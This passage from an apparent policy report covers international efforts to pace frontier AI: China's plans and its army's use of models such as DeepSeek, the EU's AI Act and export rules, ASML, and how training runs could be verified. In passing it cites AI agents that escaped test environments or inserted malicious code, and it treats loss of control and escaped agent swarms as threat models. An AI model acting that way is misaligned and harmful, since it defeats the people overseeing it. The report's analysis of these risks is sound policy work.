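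Other passages suggest greater ambition. The planners want feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would be most useful for training frontier models. They also write about securing the initiative in fierce international competition. Chorzempa sees striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI.

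China's shortage of chips makes this evidence hard to interpret, because a government that wanted to race but lacked the hardware would also emphasise applications and efficiency. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks American export controls explain why the plan tries to pool computing power nationally and send work to underused data centres. The emphasis on everyday use may therefore be partly a second choice. The documents do show that the state directs most of its visible effort at applying AI, while commercial laboratories pursue general systems with the compute they can get, though this balance could change if China had more chips.

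If an agreement restricted the training of new frontier models but not the use of existing ones, China could still meet its AI Plus targets for 2027 and 2030. A limit on deployment would directly put those targets at risk. Restricting training would still disadvantage China, because its army also depends on the civilian laboratories.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its defence and civilian sectors so that each strengthens the other. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to defence policy. The army now tries to draw on civilian technology,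 and civilian companies can compete for military contracts.

Officials use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public than they once did, but the goals have not changed. Under the new five-year plan, the armed forces are to speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and improve the channels through which they adopt advanced civilian technology. Planners also want military and civilian standards to be compatible. China is deliberately increasing what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, which would make it riskier for Beijing to let foreign inspectors examine its civilian AI.

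Both state-owned companies and companies that report no state ownership supply AI to China's army, though the policy does not turn every Chinese company into a military supplier. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 suppliers that won at least two. Eleven of the 15 most successful were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, two-thirds of them founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

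The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million, averaging about $256,000 each. The data exclude classified purchases, and some apparently private suppliers probably have hidden ties to the state. The study therefore shows that newer companies take part in military AI, but not how much of the army's AI they provide.

### The army's use of commercial models

Requests for bids reveal more about what the Chinese army wants than contract awards do. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several requests that name a commercial AI model.

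| Date | What the army unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek and other large models |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
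| Not given | A command system for a group of uncrewed vehicles | DeepSeek |

Another request concerned "psychological attack" and propaganda. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the army also wants AI to track ships and find targets on land, at sea and in space. The army evidently wants general models for much the same range of work as the Pentagon does.

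Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months that specifically requested DeepSeek's models, on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. These requests do not prove that anyone delivered a working system, and the army may still be experimenting.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that China's army has explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks for software development and AI agents (*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026). The army also uses AI for mundane tasks, such as writing medical records. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the developer Zhipu, most recently in August, though what they discussed is unknown.

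Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, it cannot see how the army uses its models or switch them off. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon is therefore very unlikely.

American models have helped too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers widely use distillation. Researchers in one intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model, intended to run entirely within military networks, on the summaries. GPT-3.5 was far behind the most advanced models by then, which suggests that even older commercial models are useful to an army.

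Slowing the development of frontier civilian AI would therefore slow the Chinese army's access to better models, as McFaul and Bresnick expect chip controls to do. A limit on new models would matter more for hacking and for controlling groups of drones than for translating documents, which existing models can do.

### A ceiling fixed while China is behind

A country that is behind has to consider whether a limit would keep it behind permanently, which depends on what the agreement restricts. The leading American laboratories currently have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. If an agreement let both sides double their compute every year, that ratio would stay the same.

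If the agreement instead set a ceiling of 16 units for everyone, the Americans would have to stop growing at once, while the Chinese could keep doubling and catch up in four years. A fixed ceiling therefore removes the leader's advantage that a limit on the rate of growth would preserve. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress is closer to a growth limit than to a ceiling, so Beijing has reason to see it as a way to keep China second.

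Time may also favour China in some respects. In an opinion article, The Brussels Times argues that China would be accepting a ceiling just as its advantages in energy were becoming clear. China builds power stations faster, and it may also face less political opposition to connecting data centres to the grid. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data centre projects worth $130 billion.

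Chinese developers also have a price advantage in models less capable than the most advanced ones. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. On OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to different models, the American share of tokens fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. These figures overstate China's position, because American laboratories still dominate the more expensive part of the market. But they give Chinese companies reason to expect to gain customers if they keep developing models.

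China has less reason to wait if chips remain the main constraint, and the November rule on remote access makes that more likely. If Chinese leaders expected the gap to widen, they would do better to negotiate while their position was still strong. Their refusal to negotiate therefore depends partly on how they expect the gap to change, and that expectation could shift as the effects of the rule become clear.

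In Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that was behind also had to fear a disaster more than the leader did before it would join a pause. China's leaders could therefore take the danger seriously and still find the American terms unacceptable.

### Beijing's replies to the slowdown proposals

Amodei's September essay called for slower development of frontier AI and tighter controls on China. Beijing responded mainly to the call for controls. On September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. He also called for open and inclusive development, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

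State newspapers were harsher. In its "Cold War playbook" editorial, the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance. But it also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

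The complaint about exclusion is only partly fair, because the third step of Amodei's plan includes China. But by then China might have to accept or reject rules it had not helped to write.

On September 18 the Global Times questioned the companies' motives. It listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, called the proposal an attempt by the front-runners to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University said established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than later entrants.

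American critics such as Karpf and Sacks raised similar points, so the objections are more than propaganda. But they concern who would write the rules and who would benefit from them. None of the replies above denied that advanced AI could escape human control or said what limit China would accept.

### Why Beijing might accept a limit

Chinese officials have themselves described the danger of losing control of AI. In his July speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control". The national standards authority and the internet regulator have also warned that AI may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, includes loss of control among the risks of AI.

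Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, joined other Chinese and Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One would bar any system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. This would restrict the automated research that worried the American signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. The Chinese scientists do not speak for their government, but their proposal shows that some researchers in China share the concern.

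The Party has another reason for caution because it wants to stay in power. A swarm of AI agents that took over computer networks would threaten any government, but especially one whose control depends on supervising those networks. China's leaders also have reason to fear an American breakthrough. Chen, the security minister, has called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. If Beijing thought the United States might soon gain a decisive advantage, a mutual limit would protect China better than a race it expected to lose.

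China's domestic rules do not yet amount to pacing. The five-year plan calls for registering algorithms, assessing their security, monitoring AI systems throughout their life cycle, and preparing early warnings and emergency responses. In the DigiChina collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes China's "trigger-based regulation", under which regulators let companies innovate and intervene quickly once a concrete risk appears. This approach works for fraud or fake videos, where regulators can learn from early cases, but it works badly for loss of control because the first serious case could be too large to contain.

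If China's leaders did decide on a limit, they could probably impose it faster than Washington could. Zhang notes that China's political hierarchy can quickly align legislation, permits and local policy when a sector is strategic. The government can also influence companies through purchasing and subsidies, including energy subsidies that have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips. But this power would not reassure the United States, because the government could also order a company to continue in secret.

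### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open weights help China compete without matching American compute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and free weights attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to the Global Times, Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads this spring, more than American models.

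To encourage open-source development, the State Council wants universities to count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and researchers' professional recognition. Companies have their own reasons to release models openly. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina collection that a laboratory short of compute can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency. Customers can run the model on their own chips, so the developer does not have to supply all the computing power.

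The policy of publishing model weights also weakens later control, because Beijing could not recall a dangerous model from users abroad, and those users can train away its political censorship. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to build most of its precautions into the model before release.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit what the model could learn about them. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot released the new model on October 23 and published its weights on November 4.

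Removing the data was real restraint, because Moonshot gave up some performance in cybersecurity, where customers also need help with defence. But the loss was only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A model that learns to program well acquires much of what it needs for hacking, even without examples of attacks. Users with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. Removing data may stop some inexperienced attackers, but it would be a smaller obstacle for an army with its own programmers.

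Moonshot also limited one ability without slowing its general progress, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still topped an index of open-weight models. The case is therefore evidence that a Chinese company will make a modest sacrifice for safety, but it doesn't show that the company would delay a frontier model. A stricter test would be whether Moonshot would withhold the weights of a model whose hacking ability it could not reduce enough.

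### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building an intergovernmental organisation around access to AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which focuses on open-source models and developing countries. Xi announced on July 17 that it had been founded in Shanghai, while The Brussels Times gives July 29 as the founding date. In June the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had invited all parties to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

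WAICO continues a policy that China set out a year earlier. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". In his speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. China will also help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system, and will work with regional groups in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Arab world to set up centres for applying AI.

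These offers appeal most to governments that cannot afford to train frontier models. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended the Shanghai conference at which Xi spoke (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Their attendance suggests whom China hopes to attract, though it did not make their countries members. The American order against Anthropic's models in June gave such governments another reason to prefer free Chinese ones.

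Critics say China is using AI to win support from developing countries against its rivals. A state broadcaster asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about this charge the day before the conference, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). The charge is plausible, but the training and weather warnings could still be useful to the countries that receive them.

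WAICO could help spread safety standards among countries that adopt Chinese models. It is less suited to slowing the development of frontier AI. Its appeal rests on giving poorer countries more AI, and they would have little reason to support a limit that seemed to keep them behind. It also could not restrain the leading American laboratories unless the United States joined or made a separate agreement with China.

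## What drives the European Union

The European Union buys most of its frontier AI from American companies, so it has few large training runs of its own to slow down. Its leaders want AI for growth and defence, as American and Chinese leaders do, but they rely on models owned by companies that a foreign government can order to cut off Europe's access. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, backed pacing in September 2026 and said in November that Europe had to speed up.

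### Two powers, three or more

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, described AI as a contest between the United States and China. He expected the two countries to take most of the gains because they had the companies, engineers, data and money. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford described Europe as a third power, whose rights-based regulation competes with America's market-led model and China's state-led one. Macron's "third way" of pooled computing power would add more centres of AI development.

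Lee's view fits the evidence on frontier models. The United States produced 59 prominent models in a year, China 35 and Europe, including Britain, two, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Such counts usually credit the models of London-based Google DeepMind to its American owner. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) notes that the technology of the EU's leading developer, the French company Mistral, lags behind that of its American and Chinese competitors.

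Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, said she hated the "mantra" that Europe had lost the AI race, according to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's envoy for industrial AI, thinks Europe can win in industrial applications. In Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*, he argues that large language models learn mostly from public data, whereas industrial applications need specialised data that European manufacturers own. He would rather invest in specialised models than pursue frontier models at any cost.

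Snabe's argument is plausible for a model that runs a turbine or inspects welds. But developers often build specialised models by adapting general ones, and a factory that adapts an American model still depends on the American supplier. Snabe also has interests in the matter. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software, and has suspended several outside roles, including a seat on a Google Cloud advisory board. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into his appointment after complaints from non-governmental organisations.

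The United States and China are the main competitors in training frontier models. The EU matters more as a regulator, a market and the home of ASML. It cannot slow frontier development by holding back its own developers, but it may be able to influence the countries and companies that can.

### Why a power that is behind may favour pacing

A country with little chance of winning gives up little by agreeing to limit the pace of development. Suppose winning is worth 1, a country would win with probability p, and the limit would lower the chance of a disaster by five percentage points. Even if the limit eliminated its chance of winning, the country would gain overall if the harm from a disaster exceeded p/0.05. A trailing country with a 27% chance would have to judge that harm to be more than 5.4 times the value of winning, while for a country with a 1% chance the threshold would be 0.2 times.

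This helps explain why the EU and China react differently although both are behind the United States. China is close enough to hope to catch up, and a limit on AI development might end that hope. Europe would suffer as much as anyone from an escaped swarm of AI agents, while most of the profits from faster development would go to American companies.

The same position reduces Europe's influence. The United States and China have little reason to offer concessions in return for European restraint, just as the weakest player in the three-player race barely affected how careful the leader could be. Pacing would also delay better models for Europe's hospitals and software companies, and a limit on the rate of growth would preserve the American lead over Europe as well as over China. Europe would benefit most if it used the time to adopt existing models and build its own capacity.

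### The speech of September 16

Four days after Amodei's essay, von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament to argue for pacing. She warned that adversaries would soon have models capable of hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She also warned of self-improving models, citing agents that had already escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. If the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, she said, Europe should be too.

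Von der Leyen said that chief executives had told the EU it was time "to pace the frontier", and promised to invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. She also announced joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she gave no date for the meeting. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), described her as backing a pause, but her own words were "slow down" and "pace". She did not propose a limit on training or a law to impose one.

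In the same speech she set out an economic strategy, arguing that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to be among those "who draw the greatest value from it". She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and all of western Europe learned to use. A year earlier she had called European AI "crucial for our independence", as heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported. The new position makes pacing easier to support, since a region that expects to profit from using AI has less to fear if frontier development slows.

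*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collects reactions from specialists. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the directness but said the speech lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the strongest systems, and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface challenged the economic strategy, warning that expertise at the frontier compounds, so Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep any advantage in applying AI.

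Lemke's objection also applies to the safety plans, because a regulator that cannot run large models or hire people who understand them has to rely on the developer's own tests.

### What followed

By early December there was no public sign that the meeting with the laboratories had taken place. The heads of government held their first summit on AI in Dublin on November 13. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, urged them to invest. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks and has warned about AI since leaving Google in 2023, spoke about the risks.

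The summit produced no limit on AI development. António Costa, president of the European Council, said that Europe's experience with the AI Act allowed it to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Estonia and Finland wanted a joint EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Leaders will discuss AI again on February 5, 2027.

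On November 30 Snabe presented a blueprint with ten initiatives. He gave Europe 12 to 18 months to accelerate its adoption of AI. Von der Leyen, whose emphasis had changed, said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here" (Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*).

The two positions are compatible in principle. A region far behind could catch up while the leaders slowed down, and a fixed ceiling on compute would leave it room to grow. But von der Leyen has not said at what level European developers would also have to slow down. That makes it easy for Washington and Beijing to dismiss her support for pacing as a request that others wait for Europe.

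### Where EU law separates civilian from military AI

The AI Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose models. An AI system is a product in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the rules for it depend on its purpose. General-purpose models have separate rules, which apply however customers later use them.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

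The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low by 2026 standards. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 100,000 reach it in about three. The law imposes duties on developers who cross the threshold but does not cap the size of a run.

The AI Act excludes any system supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. It still covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, and it covers a military system if the police start using it. When a European army adapts a commercial model for targeting, the Act does not cover the targeting system, but the developer keeps its duties for the general model it sells to everyone else.

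In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's other duties. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate. The delay did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to frontier safety. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

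A separate law, Regulation 2021/821, governs exports of dual-use goods, software and technology from the EU. Companies need a licence from their national government to export anything on a common list, which includes certain chips and chipmaking equipment. Sending software or technical data abroad electronically counts as an export. Governments can also require a licence for unlisted items if the buyer may use them for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's 1989 restriction on arms sales to China is a political declaration, which may not qualify as such an embargo.

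The list has no general entry for the weights of frontier models. The table shows how the two laws treat four common cases.

| Case | AI Act | Export regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory sells a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the EU | Full duties for the model | No licence needed for sales inside the EU |
| A European army adapts that model for targeting | Excludes the targeting system | Applies only if someone exports it |
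| A laboratory uses an unreleased model for its own research | Mostly outside the Act | Applies only if controlled technology leaves the EU |
| A developer publishes the weights of such a model | Full duties for the model | Generally exempt, as information in the public domain |

The third case is the most serious gap for efforts to control the pace of AI development. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company places a model on the EU market. A laboratory in California could therefore use an unreleased model to automate AI research, the activity von der Leyen called dangerous, with few obligations to the EU. If the laboratory later sells the resulting model in Europe, the Commission can examine it, but only after its capabilities have been developed.

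Neither the EU's AI Act nor its dual-use export regulation limits what an army inside the EU does with a general-purpose model, because the first covers products entering the European market and the second covers products leaving European territory. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a European promise to restrain military AI would need the agreement of national governments, including that of France, which has nuclear weapons and its own AI industry.

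### Chips, factories and weapons

European governments are also trying to build the capacity that pacing would restrain. Snabe's blueprint would raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. The world's stock is growing so fast that most of the compute that will exist in 2030 has yet to be built. If the stock grew tenfold and Europe started at 5%, Europe would need about 16% of the new compute to reach 15%. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, which left 22% for all other countries, including China. Europe would need almost three-quarters of that 22%, unless the American share fell.

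The main instrument is a plan for seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies could train advanced models. The Commission is mobilising around €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That is roughly a twentieth of what the biggest American technology firms will spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a dispute over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 has delayed the plan. Von der Leyen has said there can be no further delays.

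Von der Leyen estimates that technological independence, from minerals and energy to chips and applications, requires at least €500 billion, and she expects private investors to provide most of it (TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*). In late November the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to help close the funding gap, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. A proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple computing capacity within the EU and increase demand for European cloud services.

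The EU's economic motive for developing AI resembles China's. Europe could lose around 30 million workers by 2050 as its population ages, and only 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Most of the economic benefit would come from wider use of existing models, which pacing AI development would allow. The planned gigafactories are harder to reconcile with pacing, because the Commission intends each to have about 100,000 advanced chips. One site could train a model past the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in days.

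Defence is one of Snabe's six priority sectors, alongside health, transport, food and farming, manufacturing and robotics. Since 2025 the EU has also offered member states up to €150 billion in loans for joint purchases of arms, including AI. For AI and other more complex weapons, the supplier must be able to change the design without a non-European government's permission. That condition favours companies such as Helsing, a Munich firm that makes drones and AI software for combat aircraft.

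Russia's war in Ukraine gives European armies a reason to want AI systems whatever happens between the United States and China. The war also makes it more attractive in Europe to exempt military AI from limits on the pace of development. The Commission's industrial plan puts defence in the same programme as hospitals and farms, which will make military and civilian work harder to tell apart.

### When Washington closes the door

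Europeans had limited access to frontier models even before the American order against Anthropic's models in June. In May OpenAI agreed to give European partners its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, while Anthropic was still deciding whether to give the EU access to Mythos, which several American banks already had. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată* reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get access. Nagel wanted fair competition, but access also mattered for security, because a bank that cannot search its own software with the best model may miss flaws that an attacker with that model could find.

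The June order turned this inconvenience into a strategic problem. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said it showed that Europe could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" (WTOP News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Days later, at the G7 summit in France, von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, urged the United States to share its best models. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reports that diplomats discussed sharing the models with a group of "trusted partners", partly to strengthen defences against China.

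Chinese open weights are an uncertain alternative. Von der Leyen noted on November 30 that China had proposed export controls on model weights in October. Models already in circulation would remain available, but Europe could lose access to the next generation. She warned that Europe's progress would be "at the mercy of others" if it had to rely on foreign AI.

This dependence creates conflicting aims for European policy. Slower progress in frontier AI would give Europe time to reduce its reliance on others, but Europe also needs American goodwill to get access to the models that already exist. The Commission could hardly impose a harsh penalty on an American laboratory without considering whether Washington would restrict access again in response. *EU Review* (2026), published by the IIEA, a Dublin research institute, describes a similar difficulty with the technology package that the Commission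 proposed in June. The package was meant to reduce dependence on the United States while avoiding conflict with it, and critics thought it might do neither.

### Access to the European market

The EU's market is its most direct source of power over American laboratories. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or reduce its risks.

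Suppose the Commission refused to let laboratories sell a new model until they showed that they had tested it for loss of control. Bradford's earlier work on what she calls the "Brussels effect" suggests that companies would follow such a rule worldwide if they valued the European market and if making a separate version for it would be expensive. Frontier models fit the second condition well, since a laboratory is unlikely to train a second one from scratch for Europe. A European rule about how developers train or test a model could therefore change practice in California.

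Releases are much easier to separate by region, because a company can switch a service off in Europe and keep it running elsewhere. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed AI features there. If laboratories withheld frontier models, Europeans would lose access while development continued. The Trump administration, which already presses the EU to soften its digital rules, might also retaliate with tariffs.

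The European Union's threat to exclude developers from its market is most credible when the demand is modest and costs less than leaving, such as independent tests or prompt incident reports. A demand to delay the next generation of models by a year would probably fail, because a laboratory that complied could be overtaken by one that gave up its European customers. Such a demand would also have little effect on a Chinese developer that gives its model weights away.

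### ASML

Because the Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, the company's monopoly gives the Dutch government influence over every advanced chip factory. Since September 2023, the government has required licences for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines, using a clause in the EU's export regulation that lets governments control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

The Dutch government could tighten these controls against China by blocking more sales of older machines, or of the spare parts and repairs that keep installed machines working. Chinese factories, which already waste most of the advanced chips they make, would then produce even fewer usable ones. ASML expects a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China and would lose some of them, and Beijing could restrict the supply of minerals that European industry needs. Tighter controls would mainly lengthen the American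 lead, so they would do little to slow frontier AI development unless the United States used the extra time to slow down.

Stopping deliveries of chipmaking machines to the factories that serve American companies would affect the frontier more, but slowly. TSMC's installed machines would continue to print chips, so the world's stock of compute would keep growing, though it would be hard to keep doubling output without new machines. Stopping deliveries could not prevent a training run that a laboratory planned for next month, but it might suit a long-term agreement to limit the growth of compute.

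Withholding ASML's machines from the United States would also invite a powerful response. The most advanced machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego, and Washington could cut off the supply of parts. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence through NATO, and its government would face most of the consequences of a policy chosen for all of Europe. A threat to withhold the machines is therefore barely credible. ASML could be more useful in an agreement that Washington and Beijing both accepted, because a single supplier's deliveries are easier to limit than thousands of data centres.

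ASML also links Europe's hardware industry to its AI model developers. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. A policy that cut ASML's income could therefore weaken a main backer of the developer that Europe hopes will give it independence.

### Middle powers together

Canada, Britain and Japan share the EU's problem to varying degrees. None of the four controls frontier AI, and all would suffer if it went wrong. Together they have a larger market and more expertise than the EU alone. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off, which shows that a country can gain deep access to a frontier model without building one. Von der Leyen has proposed working with Canada and Britain, which would give the EU a share in the knowledge gained from such access. She also wants to widen the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance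 on AI and security.

If these countries agreed on one set of tests and accepted each other's results, a laboratory could satisfy all of them at once. The laboratory would also find it harder to escape a demand by leaving one market. Shared incident reports could warn all the countries after an accident in one of them.

On November 9 Macron gathered about 50 participants for talks that led to the Paris Call, a declaration on independent evaluations, incident reports and developers' responsibilities. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Google, Meta and xAI were not among the signatories. Japan and Britain took part in the talks but were not among the first states to sign. Britain hopes to win support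 for a "Manchester Compact" in 2027.

The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The Commission supervises frontier models under EU law, but three member states made commitments on them without the other 24. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Developers promised to build ways of interrupting their models, but no international body can order them to interrupt one, as Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out.

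The coalition's members also want different things from it. Canada and France are promoting their own AI companies, and most members want to stay on good terms with Washington. The United States could draw them away from a common position by offering each government early access to models separately. The coalition would be harder to divide if it had its own computing power to share, but Europe's gigafactories do not yet have a budget.

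## What rivals could verify, and what inspection gives away

The UK AI Security Institute can examine an American model because OpenAI gives it access. The United States and China would have to check on each other without that goodwill, in data centres that their armed forces may also use. Engineers have proposed many ways to do this, and some are ready now. The hard part is confirming that a rival's declarations omit nothing important, without learning so much that the rival refuses the check.

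### A duty to declare training runs

A simple agreement would require both countries to announce every training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this case to work out what verification requires. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, and failing to declare a run would be a breach. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping anything. Daley thinks it could appeal to both governments if neither expected a small lead to last.

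The first task is to count. The compute in a training run is

number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds.

Chips run below their top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of that top speed they achieve in practice. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

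Inspectors could check the number of chips and the dates fairly easily, but utilisation depends on how well engineers have organised the work. If utilisation could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the total could be between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25, an inspector who knew only the chips and dates could not tell whether the developer had to declare the run. The agreement would also have to say when two runs count as one. A developer that trained for 45 days, stopped, and later continued from the same weights for another 45 days would stay below the threshold each time.

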